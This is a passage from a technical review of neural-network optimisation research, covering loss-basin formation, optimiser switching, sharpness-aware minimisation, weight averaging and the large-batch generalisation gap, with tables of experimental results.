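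Fort and colleagues obtained a similar result with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and with several other small networks. They conclude that the basin is determined within two to three epochs, although their curves show the barrier for individual networks falling close to zero between two and five epochs. At a batch size of 128, Frankle's 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 are about five epochs, so the studies roughly agree. The barrier disappeared just as early when the learning rate stayed constant for all 200 epochs, so lowering the rate does not explain the result.

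They also examined what the network still learns after this point. They replaced the network from a chosen epoch onward with its linear approximation, whose outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. An approximation made after three or four epochs had a third of the error of one made at the start, but it matched ordinary training only if they made it after 30 to 90 epochs. The approximation did worse than training at an extremely low learning rate only when they made it in the first few epochs, before the barrier had disappeared.

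For some time after the basin had become fixed, training at an ordinary learning rate gave a lower test error than training at an extremely low one. This favours the explanation based on convergence within a basin. The evidence would be stronger if the barrier between the low-rate and ordinary-rate runs had been measured, since runs with different learning rates can end up in different basins even when runs with different data orders do not.

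In these experiments, fresh noise keeps pushing the copies apart. Kwok and colleagues removed it by giving both copies the same examples in the same order and changing the weights of one copy once. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of training led to a large barrier even when it was only 0.01% as large as the random starting weights. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training led to much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights had any effect. Aligning the hidden units did not lower the barriers, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than reordered versions of the same one.

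Training settings affect how long a small change can still send a network into a different basin. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, networks were less sensitive to a small change with a batch four times larger, or with a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises gradually. They were more sensitive with Adam. This agrees with the idea that strong noise delays the choice of basin. However, the changed and unchanged copies trained with identical noise, so the noise itself did not separate them. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch may instead lead training through regions where small differences grow faster.

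Longer pretraining does not always make a network less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps of pretraining. On a task that requires deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the model pretrained longest had the largest barriers. A network whose basin is settled for one task can therefore still end up in different basins when it is trained on the next.

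The networks' mistakes are harder to interpret than the barriers. Fort and colleagues found that copies made later disagreed less, and that the disagreement continued to fall after the barrier had reached zero. Frankle and colleagues found almost the same number of differing labels regardless of when they made the copies, and they found no relation between this number and the barrier in full-size networks. Neither result supports using disagreement as a substitute for interpolation, because two networks in one basin can still disagree on many images.

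### Switching the optimiser late in training

The experiments above keep the settings constant after copying. Im, Tao and Branson (2016), in *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, changed the optimiser instead. They trained the image classifiers VGG and Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10, and a small network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, runs of 200 epochs switched optimisers after 50, 100 or 150 epochs. All runs had the same starting weights and the same sequence of batches.

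A region of high loss separated the final networks for every pair of optimisers and every switching time, even when the switch came after 150 epochs and training accuracy had nearly levelled off. Within a few epochs of the switch, training accuracy moved to the level typical of the new optimiser. The distance from the starting weights also approached the value typical of that optimiser. When Network-in-Network switched from Adam to SGD, the weights moved back towards their starting point.

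This result is compatible with the finding that the basin becomes fixed in the first few per cent of training if "fixed" means fixed against changes in the data order, with the settings unchanged. When Im and colleagues switched optimisers, they also changed the learning rate, for example from 0.001 with Adam to 0.01 with SGD. A minimum that is stable for one optimiser and learning rate may be unstable for another, so the new optimiser can drive the weights out of a basin even when random noise could not.

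Their networks used batch normalisation, and their optimisers produced weights of different lengths, which distorts the shape of the barrier on the line. That alone probably doesn't explain the barriers. Im and colleagues recomputed the means and variances from training data, and found that networks trained with different optimisers gave different labels to about 8% of validation images. The networks are therefore not reordered copies of one solution, which would give the same labels. With error rates of about 11%, independent mistakes would produce a disagreement of about 21%, so the distance as Fort and colleagues define it is roughly 0.4. The 8% should be compared with the disagreement between two runs that use the same optimiser and different data orders, because those runs also disagree on some images.

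Im and colleagues found that a late switch of optimiser can change the basin, although validation accuracy hardly differed between the optimisers. Neither explanation predicts this combination, because both account for differences in test error and here there was almost none. Late switches to SAM, however, do lower test error.

The lack of a difference may depend on batch normalisation. When Im and colleagues removed it, solution quality depended much more on the starting weights, and the loss between solutions became wide and bumpy instead of rising in one sharp peak.

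### Whether the starting point still matters at the end

If the outcome depends on the basin and the basin depends on the start of training, differences between starting points should persist in the test error. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* by training ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights at scales from 0.1 to 2.5 times a reference size, with ten random seeds for each scale. They measured the spread, which is the difference in average test accuracy between the best and worst scale.

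| Training procedure | Spread, batch size 16 | Spread, batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

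With SGD at the lowest learning rate and a batch size of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. A standard recipe, with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a mild penalty on large weights and randomly altered images, removed the spread and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

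Das and colleagues explain the pattern with quantities that add up over training. In the two-weight example, the starting point sets u² − v², and each finite step then shrinks it by a fraction η²r², where r is the error. The part of r² that comes from batch noise is proportional to 1/B, so under SGD the effect of the starting point fades as the sum of η²/B over the steps grows. A penalty of strength λ on large weights shrinks u² − v² at a rate proportional to ηλ, and Adam changes it by an amount proportional to η. At low learning rates η is much larger than η², so the effect of the starting point fades much sooner under Adam.

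For SGD at the lowest learning rate and a batch size of 128, this clock reaches 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 16, it reaches 4.7 in 300 epochs. Two runs with the same number of epochs can therefore differ more than 6,000-fold on this clock, which tracks how much of the starting point training has erased. Das and colleagues derive the clocks from simple linear networks, and the measured sensitivities at different batch sizes line up only approximately when plotted against them.

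With Adam and small batches, the gap between starting scales closed before the network fitted the training set. With batches of 128 or more, it closed afterwards, while the weights kept moving among solutions that fit the data. The later closing looks like convergence within a basin, but Das and colleagues did not report whether barriers separated the networks before and after it. The study refutes a simple form of basin selection in which the starting weights determine test error regardless of the training that follows. It does not show whether a good procedure leads every start to a good basin early or improves the solution later.

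### Early fixing does not make a basin better

After the first part of training, the data order no longer changes the basin. The branching studies behind this finding do not show that the choice of basin affects test error, or that batch size, learning rate or optimiser leads to a better one. Both copies had the same settings, and a copy that ended in another basin could do equally well.

The accuracies that Frankle and colleagues list suggest that this is common. ResNet-20s trained from three different sets of starting weights had an average accuracy of 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. These networks almost certainly lie in different basins under the straight-path definition. Lowering the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the average to 88.8%, a much larger change. The low rate may lead to a worse group of basins, or to worse points within equally good basins.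 Comparing copies trained with the same settings cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

In pruned networks, basin and accuracy did change together. Frankle and colleagues kept the 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights that were largest after training, reset them to their starting values, and trained them again. This pruned network was 3.2 points less accurate than the full one, and copies trained with different data orders ended in different basins. When they instead reset the weights to their values at step 500, the copies ended in the same basin, and accuracy recovered at about the same reset step. But the less accurate networks also did not fit the training set completely, so at least part of their deficit comes from not reaching low training loss. Basin selection concerns differences between solutions that all reach low training loss.

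Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, come closer to testing whether the optimiser chooses the region. They prove that it can in a small constructed case with two hidden units. The perfect solutions that satisfy the limit on weight size for AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight a little at each step) lie in one connected piece, and those that satisfy Muon's limit lie in another. With squared loss, any path between the pieces, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½.

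In wide networks with one hidden layer, the perfect solutions form a single connected set, so no barrier separates them. Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models of 30 to 50 million weights. Pairs of models trained with the same optimiser had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on the straight line between them, even after alignment. Along a path with one trainable bend, the barriers were 0.06 or less.

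The loss along a bent path between an AdamW model and a Muon model rose only about 0.06 above the level expected from the ends. This barrier was about as low as the barrier between two solutions from one optimiser. The two optimisers still produced recognisably different solutions, as the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses substantially, rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. A barrier between runs with settings A and B is evidence about the settings only if it is higher than the barriers between two A runs and between two B runs.

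To show that an optimiser setting selects a better basin, an experiment would have to vary the setting early in training and hold it constant afterwards. Several networks would train with setting A, and several with setting B, until the basin is fixed. Each network would then be copied several times to form a family, and all the copies would continue with the same setting but different data orders. If test error varies more between families than between copies in one family, the basin matters. If the families that began with A have lower average error, and barriers separate them from the families that began with B, the early setting selected better basins. The grid of learning rates and batch sizes in the study by Yang and colleagues changed the noise for the whole of each run, so it could not isolate the effect of the early part.

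## Evidence from sharpness-aware minimisation

Im and colleagues switched between optimisers that reached nearly the same accuracy, so their experiments could not show which part of training is responsible for an improvement in test error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does improve test error. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, the test error was 4.75% with SGD and 3.94% with SAM, although both networks fitted all the training images. An experimenter can turn SAM on or off at any step to find out when in training the improvement arises.

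### How SAM computes an update

Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in a paper published in 2021. Its objective replaces the loss at a point with the highest loss within a small distance ρ of that point:

minimise over w: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

Near a minimum with zero training loss and sharpness S, the highest loss within distance ρ, which SAM minimises, is about ½Sρ². In the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² and ρ = 0.05, this gives 0.011 at (2.9, 0.345), where the sharpness is 8.53, and 0.0025 at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. The ordinary training loss is almost exactly zero at both points, but SAM's objective at the flatter one is about a quarter of its value at the sharper one. SAM's design therefore suggests that it searches for flat minima.

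Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too much computation. SAM estimates it with one uphill step of length ρ, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

w̃ = w + ρ ∇L_B(w) / ‖∇L_B(w)‖

new w = w − η ∇L_B(w̃)

Here L_B is the loss on the current batch, and both steps use the same batch.

The SAM update can lower the sharpness without calculating it. In the two-weight network, the uphill step lands on the wall of the valley, where the downhill direction points slightly towards the flatter end. Once the network fits well, each full-batch SAM step multiplies u² − v² by about 1 − 2ηρ². With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, u² − v² halves in about 13,000 steps, and the sharpness falls from 8.53 to 4.6. Under gradient descent with the same learning rate, the sharpness stays at 8.53. The training loss remains below 0.0001, and the barrier on the straight line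 between the first and last points is less than 0.0004. SAM can therefore move the weights a long way within one basin without any visible rise in loss.

Several variants change the uphill step. USAM leaves out the division by the gradient's length, so the step shrinks as the network fits the data better. ASAM adapts the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights, to remove the effect of rescaling on sharpness. The number of examples that share an uphill step, m, also matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared SAM with m = 128 to moving the weights in a random direction and to computing the uphill step on a different batch from the downhill step. Only SAM with m = 128 lowered the test error substantially.

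They also tested whether a small m helps because it makes the search for the worst nearby point more accurate. Taking ten uphill steps instead of one gave no noticeable improvement. SAM with a small m still helped networks that used a different kind of normalisation, so batch normalisation doesn't explain the benefit either. The theoretical guarantee that Foret and colleagues gave for SAM would rank m = 128 as the worst of the three methods. The flatness of the full training loss therefore doesn't fully explain why SAM works.

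### Switching SAM on and off

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, switching from SGD to SAM or from SAM to SGD after a chosen share of the epochs. On CIFAR-100, networks that switched from SAM to SGD within the first 70% of training generalised no better than networks trained with SGD throughout. This counts against the idea that early SAM leads the weights into a better basin. Using SAM only towards the end of training did lower the test error significantly.

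The test error changed smoothly with the switching time, which they took as a sign that the runs end at different points in one connected valley. Their interpolation is better evidence, since averages can hide jumps in single runs. They interpolated linearly between a ResNet-18 trained with SGD on CIFAR-10 and a copy that had used SAM for roughly the last 10% of epochs, and found that the two lay in the same basin. To get this effect, they raised ρ from its usual best value of 0.1 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

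In their 2024 study of late SAM, Zhou and colleagues tested how few epochs of SAM are enough to match using it throughout training. They mainly used a WideResNet-16-8, a ResNet with 16 layers and eight times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ρ = 0.05. All runs had the same starting weights, batch order and settings, so they were identical until the first switch. Between one and five final epochs of SAM gave nearly the same test error and test loss as 200 epochs of SAM, and sharpness fell to nearly the same level. Because each SAM update computes two gradients, training with five final epochs of SAM takes about as much computation as 205 ordinary epochs, compared with 400 for SAM throughout.

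The learning rate during those final epochs was 0.004, compared with 0.1 at the start. Summed over all epochs, the learning rate is about 7.5, and the last five epochs contribute 0.02, or less than 0.3%. Late SAM lowered the test error even though so little movement remained, so a move to a distant basin is an unlikely explanation.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in other settings:

- a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100;
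- VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10;
- small vision transformers on CIFAR-100 that used Adam before the switch;
- training with squared loss, and with ASAM or USAM in place of SAM.

These are all small-image classification tasks, so the result may not carry over to larger data sets or to language models.

Reversing the order removed most of the benefit. WideResNets trained with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest generalised considerably worse than networks trained with SAM throughout, and their sharpness was higher. Zhou and colleagues also varied ρ from 0.02 to 0.2 during the SAM phase. With SAM throughout, a larger ρ gave a lower test error. With SGD at the end, the value of ρ made no significant difference, even when SAM had covered 80% of training. If early SAM chose the basin, a larger ρ should have had some effect on the final test error.

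They tried the same procedure with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it fail. Networks that used it only for the last 20 of 200 epochs resisted such images about as well as networks that used it throughout, and their error on unaltered images rose only slightly. Adversarial training changes the training data and not only the optimiser, so training minimises a different loss after the switch. The result shows that late training can quickly change a network's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about which solution an optimiser reaches when the problem stays the same.

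### Why a late switch moves the weights

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by linear stability. They proved that SAM's limit on ‖H‖, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, is stricter than SGD's. A minimum where SAM can stay must satisfy

‖H‖² × (1 + ρ²μ₀‖H‖² / B) ≤ B / (η²μ₀)

where μ₀ again measures how strongly the gradient noise concentrates in the steep directions. Setting ρ to zero gives the limit for SGD.

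The proof tracks the expected loss through both steps of an update. The uphill step multiplies the loss by at least the factor in brackets, because noise in the batch gradient moves the weights in directions where the loss rises steeply. The downhill step then multiplies it by at least η²μ₀‖H‖²/B, as an SGD step would. If the product of the two factors exceeds 1, the loss grows exponentially and SAM leaves the minimum.

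With η = 0.1, B = 400 and μ₀ = 1, SGD can stay where ‖H‖ is at most 200. For SAM, the limit is 182 with ρ = 0.05 and 125 with ρ = 0.2. If SGD has settled at exactly 200 and the run then switches to SAM with ρ = 0.05, the expected loss grows by at least 25% per step, or nearly 90-fold in 20 steps.

The growth does not continue for ever. Zhou and colleagues argue that the valley's walls curve less as they rise, so SAM becomes stable again higher up. It then descends to a flatter point in the same valley. Their small example is a network with two weights and the loss

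L(u, v) = ½ tanh²(v tanh(u))

The loss is zero wherever v = 0, and the sharpness there is tanh²(u). SGD settles at a point with a large u, and after the switch SAM climbs the valley wall and comes down at a smaller u. The sharpness is 0.93 at u = 2 and 0.21 at u = 0.5. Every point with v = 0 computes the same function, so the example illustrates the movement but not the reduction in test error. The paper treats the line u = 0 as a separate valley, but the two lines cross at (0, 0), so they form one basin if the connecting path may be curved.

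Measurements on real networks agree with this account. Averaged over 100 trials, the training loss rose exponentially after the switch from SGD to SAM and then gradually fell. The loss had no barrier along the straight line between the SGD solution and the solution reached after the switch, and it curved less near the latter.

The theory behind the account is less certain than the measurements. It uses squared loss, a network with one output, and a linear approximation of the network around the minimum. It also assumes that the uphill and downhill steps use independent batches and that the uphill step is a fixed multiple of the gradient. Standard SAM uses the same batch for both steps, and its uphill step has a fixed length. USAM, whose uphill step is a fixed multiple of the gradient, gave the same late benefit in experiments, so the assumption about the uphill step's size probably matters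 little.

SAM has to leave the SGD solution only if SGD has settled close to its own stability limit. *The alignment property of SGD noise* found that SGD did this for VGG-16 and VGG-19, but this need not hold in other settings. The proof that SAM stays in the valley assumes a single weight, full-batch training, and valley walls whose curvature decreases with height. In an exactly quadratic valley, the same update would carry the weights out.

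The proof that SAM then converges quickly assumes a learning rate of at most 1/(2S_max), where S_max is the highest sharpness anywhere in the landscape. Together with the proof's other conditions, this makes the expected loss shrink at every step from any starting point. The proof therefore cannot apply to the sharp minimum where the expected loss grows, and can describe only the flatter region that the weights reach afterwards. The argument combines results about different landscapes, and no single theorem covers the whole movement from the sharp minimum to the flatter region.

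The two-weight example also shows that SAM can reach a flatter point without instability, since it drifted there without first climbing out of a minimum. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, though, training loss rose after the switch, which suggests that instability did play a part.

### When ordinary training undoes the gain

The two switching studies seem to disagree about what happens after a switch from SAM back to SGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network that had already converged with SAM kept its low test error when SGD took over for the last part of training. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the gain disappeared. Their settings differed in several ways:

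| | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | WideResNet-16-8 |
| Total length | 1,000 epochs | 200 epochs |
| SGD after the switch | About 100 epochs | 40 epochs |
| Learning rate after the switch | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Learning rate summed over those epochs | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| SAM's gain | Kept | Mostly lost |

The figures for Andriushchenko and Flammarion are approximate because their paper describes the switch as covering roughly the last 10% of epochs, but elsewhere refers to 1,000 epochs of SAM before it.

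The pull towards lower loss, which tends to raise sharpness during ordinary training, explains the loss of the gain better than linear stability does. Zhou and colleagues describe the weights as escaping the flat minimum, but SAM's stability limit is stricter than SGD's, so SGD could stay at any minimum within SAM's limit at the same learning rate and batch size. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch SAM with a learning rate η of 0.01, then switched to gradient descent after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Each time, the sharpness rose quickly and then hovered around 200, which is 2/η.

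This pull requires some remaining training loss and enough steps at a high enough learning rate to reduce it. The summed learning rates in the table are similar, so the distance the weights could travel after the switch probably differs too little to explain the disagreement. The state of the network at the switch differs more. In the longer runs, SAM trained for about 150 epochs at the final learning rate before SGD took over, compared with 40 in the shorter ones. The comparison doesn't include the training loss at the switch, and the nearest figures are the losses at the end of full 1,000-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, which were 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 with SGD. After such a long run, little loss remained to pull the weights towards sharper points.

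Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own results fit this explanation. Switching from SAM to SGD after 70% of 1,000 epochs leaves 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 and 250 at 0.001. The learning rates over those epochs sum to 0.75, over seven times the sum for a switch at 90%, and with the earlier switch SAM's gain on CIFAR-100 disappeared. On this explanation, both studies agree that SAM's gain fades when SGD still has substantial training to do and survives when the network has almost finished training.

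Results for the smaller networks complicate the explanation. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, Zhou and colleagues found that the gap to full SAM was substantial only when SAM covered less than about 60% of the 160 epochs. Switching at that point leaves 64 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, which sums to 0.64 over those epochs, yet using SAM for longer before the switch preserved some of its benefit. The amount of remaining training alone therefore cannot predict the outcome across architectures. A direct test would switch from SAM to SGD at several fixed values of the training loss and continue at several learning rates to separate the two causes.

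These results still do not support the simple form of basin selection. In the shorter runs, training with SGD at a low learning rate removed the benefit of SAM within 40 epochs, and five epochs of SAM at the same rate were enough to obtain it. If a high barrier separated the better solutions from the worse ones, neither change should have been so easy.

### A network in which the whole loss history counts

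Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a result in which early training matters more. Their model is a diagonal linear network, which gives each input xⱼ its own pair of weights, uⱼ and vⱼ, and predicts the sum of the terms uⱼvⱼxⱼ. It is like many copies of the two-weight network side by side. There are many more inputs than training examples, only a few inputs affect the correct answer, and infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data.

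The starting point determines which perfect fit gradient flow reaches. If all the pairs start with a small scale α, the result is close to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Such a fit is usually sparse, which is what this problem needs. With a large α, the result is closer to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the prediction over many inputs. SAM reaches the fit that gradient flow would have reached from a smaller α:

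α_SAM ≈ α × exp(−ρΔ)

The average of Δ over the inputs is approximately the area under the training loss curve when each example has its own uphill step, and approximately that area divided by n when all n examples share one. For example, if the area is 10 and ρ is 0.1, the effective scale falls to about 37% of its starting value with separate steps, but only to about 95% when 20 examples share one step. This agrees with the finding that SAM works best when few examples share a step.

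In the two-weight network, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, but a SAM step without normalisation multiplies it by about 1 − 4ηρL when ρ is small, where L is the current loss. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about exp(−4ρ × area under the loss curve), so slower convergence brings u² − v² closer to zero. The early steps should usually contribute most because the loss is highest then.

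Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the theorem to explain their switching results. Switching to SAM late in training adds only a small area, but this can be enough if ρ is large. Switching from SAM to SGD late preserves the benefit because SAM has already accumulated a large area. In a diagonal network, they raised ρ from 0.175 to 10 when they switched from gradient descent to SAM, because gradients near a minimum are tiny. SAM then moved from the gradient descent solution to one that generalised better, with no loss barrier on the straight line between them.

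The explanation fits the switch at the end of training, but not the switch at 70%. By that point SAM had covered the whole period of high loss, so the theorem would predict that most of the gain remains. However, none of it remained on CIFAR-100. Finite steps do not explain this discrepancy, because in the two-weight network they only shrink u² − v² further. Something missing from the diagonal network, such as the rise in sharpness during ordinary training, must explain why the gain disappeared.

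### Effects early in training

SAM has a different effect on classifiers. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, studied diagonal linear networks trained with logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end with the same classifier. With two layers, standard SAM still ends in the same direction as gradient descent if the loss goes to zero and the direction converges, but it can behave very differently along the way.

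They analysed one training example in which feature j has strength μⱼ. Let βⱼ be the weight that the network gives to this feature. Apart from a rescaling of time, βⱼ grows at the rate

rⱼ = 2μⱼ × (1 − ρμⱼ / n)

where n increases with the size of the weights. Gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. Suppose that SAM uses ρ = 1 and that the two features have strengths 1 and 2. When n = 2.4, the weaker feature grows at a rate of 1.17 and the stronger one at 0.67. When n = 10, the rates are 1.8 and 3.2, and the stronger feature takes over. If n is below 1, both rates are negative and the network shrinks towards zero.

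The order in which features appear therefore depends on the starting scale. If the weights start very small, they collapse to zero and the network learns nothing. With an intermediate start, weaker features appear before stronger ones, and with a large start, the strongest feature dominates from the beginning. In the intermediate case, the training loss stays on a plateau while the weaker features grow, then drops quickly after the stronger ones take over. This sequence is caused by dividing by the gradient's length, a step that the theorem about the area under the loss curve omits.

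Moon and colleagues also analysed a variant of SAM that moves every weight by the same amount, ρ. In a two-layer network, a feature whose weights start below ρ shrinks to zero and never recovers. This alone can make the final classifier rely on a weak feature, so the early effect is permanent. In experiments with small convolutional networks on MNIST, standard SAM emphasised weak background pixels more than gradient descent did.

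This is the clearest theoretical case for an early effect of SAM, and it comes from very simple networks. Only the variant has a permanent effect. With standard SAM, the difference disappears in the limit, but real runs stop earlier, so a network may keep some of its emphasis on weaker features. In the switching experiments, using SAM for 80% of a run left little gain, which limits how much this emphasis could matter for ordinary test error. Features that hardly affect ordinary test error could still differ.

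Experiments with label noise also suggest that SAM has an effect before convergence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion replaced 60% of the training labels with random ones and compared ResNets trained with SGD and with SAM. SAM gave noticeably lower test error throughout training, not only near a minimum. Later in training, the SAM networks also began to fit the wrong labels, and their test error increased. An early benefit can still be useful to an engineer who stops training early, even if a long period of SGD would remove it.

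Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, measured how well networks represent each of two features that both predict the answer during training. In Waterbirds, for example, photographs of water birds usually have water in the background. To test each feature, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the network's last hidden layer, using data in which the two features were unrelated. A low error means that the network represents the feature well. SGD tends to learn the easier feature well and the harder one poorly.

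| Data set | Ordinary test error, SGD | Ordinary test error, SAM | Harder feature, SGD | Harder feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 4.7% | 4.3% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 5.2% | 4.6% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR and MNIST images combined | 0.1% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST images combined | 0.5% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM improved the harder feature on all four data sets, although the two methods had almost the same ordinary test error on the combined images. Springer and colleagues attribute this to two changes in the update. The gradient at the perturbed point weights the training examples more equally, so examples that the network already classifies well contribute more. It also reduces the effective learning rate of well-learned features, which gives the network more opportunity to learn the others.

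They isolated these changes in a small problem with an easy feature, whose classes a straight line can separate, and a harder one shaped like a spiral. SGD and SAM both learned the labels perfectly, but only SAM represented the spiral well. A simplified version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer was enough to produce this effect.

These changes affect each step of training and do not depend on the weights being near a minimum or on a choice between basins. The experiments compared whole runs with SAM to whole runs with SGD, so they cannot show whether the better features come from the early steps or would also appear after a few late epochs of SAM. Measuring the harder feature after switching partway through training, from SAM to SGD and from SGD to SAM, would answer that.

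### Weight averaging and full SAM runs

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) also moves a solution within its basin, but without SAM's extra gradient computation. It keeps a running average of the weights the optimiser visits late in training, usually adding one set per epoch from about three-quarters of the way through. Because these weights move around the edges of a low-loss region and rarely reach its centre, their average tends to lie closer to the centre.

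*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Liu et al., 2022) compared SWA, SAM and the average of weights visited by SAM with ordinary training on 42 tasks. It examined two of the networks in detail, a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarises Python code. It measured sharpness as the median over batches of the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

| Method | WideResNet, sharpness | WideResNet, test accuracy | Graph network, sharpness | Graph network, F1 score |
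|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 673 | 80.9% | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| SWA | 265 | 82.6% | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| SAM | 237 | 82.8% | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| Average of SAM's weights | 117 | 83.2% | 10.0 | 16.8 |

There was no barrier on the straight line between the ordinary solution and the SWA solution for either network. SWA therefore obtained most of SAM's gain on the WideResNet, and more than SAM's gain on the graph network, inside the basin that ordinary training had already reached. The graph network improved even though SWA did not make its solution any flatter, which bears on whether flatness itself lowers test error.

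With SAM, however, a high barrier separated the solution from the ordinary one in both networks. All the methods started from the same weights, but SAM used its own update from the first step. Kaddour and colleagues concluded that SAM finds a different and better basin. In the switching studies, runs that switched to SAM late in training stayed in the original basin. The two results are compatible because a full SAM run differs from the ordinary run during the early period, when even a tiny change can send two runs into different basins.

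Kaddour and colleagues' main comparison includes no pair of ordinary runs with different seeds, so the barrier may be no higher than the one between any two separate runs. Zhou and colleagues trained the same type of WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and got nearly the full benefit of SAM by switching to it late in training. The change of basin in a full SAM run therefore looks like a side effect of early differences between the runs rather than the cause of the lower test error.

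One case where SAM failed to help gives basin selection some support. On a protein function prediction task, SAM performed about as well as Adam, and the two solutions appeared to share a basin in test loss. SAM therefore changed the basin only in the two examples where it helped. Three cases are too few to establish a connection, particularly since SWA improved results in both of those examples without changing the basin.

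Position within a basin still matters for a network trained with SAM throughout. Kaddour and colleagues found that SAM's solutions often lay close to a steep side of the basin, where the loss a short distance away in one direction was about twice the loss at the same distance in the opposite direction. Averaging the weights that SAM visited moved the solution away from that side and raised the score of both networks. This average did better than the weaker of SWA and SAM on 39 of 42 tasks.

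The size and even the direction of these gains depended on the task. SAM did best on seven of the ten language tasks, while SWA improved on ordinary training in ten of the twelve graph tasks. Across all methods and tasks, the change from ordinary training ranged from a loss of 0.46 points to a gain of 2.60. Any explanation of how SAM lowers test error must therefore also account for the tasks where it has no effect or slightly worsens the result.

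## Evidence from large and small batches

The large-batch generalisation gap is harder to interpret than the effect of SAM, because SAM changes little besides the update rule, while a larger batch changes several things at once. Each step has less noise, and a run with the same number of epochs makes fewer updates. In networks with batch normalisation, a larger batch can also change the loss that training minimises. Much of the research between 2016 and 2021 tried to find out which of these differences causes the gap.

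### Sharper solutions from large batches

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with a batch size of 256 and again with batches of 10% of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used Adam for both batch sizes, ran each setting from five random starting points, and continued until the training loss stopped improving.

Sharpness was measured by searching for the highest loss reachable when each weight w changes by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1). It equals 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss.

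| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
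| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had fitted their data. For the deep CIFAR-100 network, the large-batch solution had a sharpness of 422, which means that tiny changes to the weights could raise the loss by at least 4.2. For comparison, random guessing among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6. The rise for the small-batch solution was about 0.13. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of directions.

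Test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training, so the gap was not overfitting in the usual sense, and stopping earlier would not have helped. The difference in sharpness does not predict the size of the gap. On MNIST, the large-batch solution was 167 times as sharp but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. This measure of sharpness also depends on the scale of the weights, which can change without changing the network's predictions.

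Keskar and colleagues attributed the generalisation gap to large-batch training having too little noise to push the weights out of sharp basins. They based this on three observations. Small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch solutions. In 100-epoch runs, test accuracy dropped sharply once the batch size passed a threshold, about 500 for the shallow CIFAR-10 network and about 15,000 for the speech network. Large-batch and small-batch runs also had similar sharpness while the loss was high. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch run, but in the small-batch run it stayed level and then fell.

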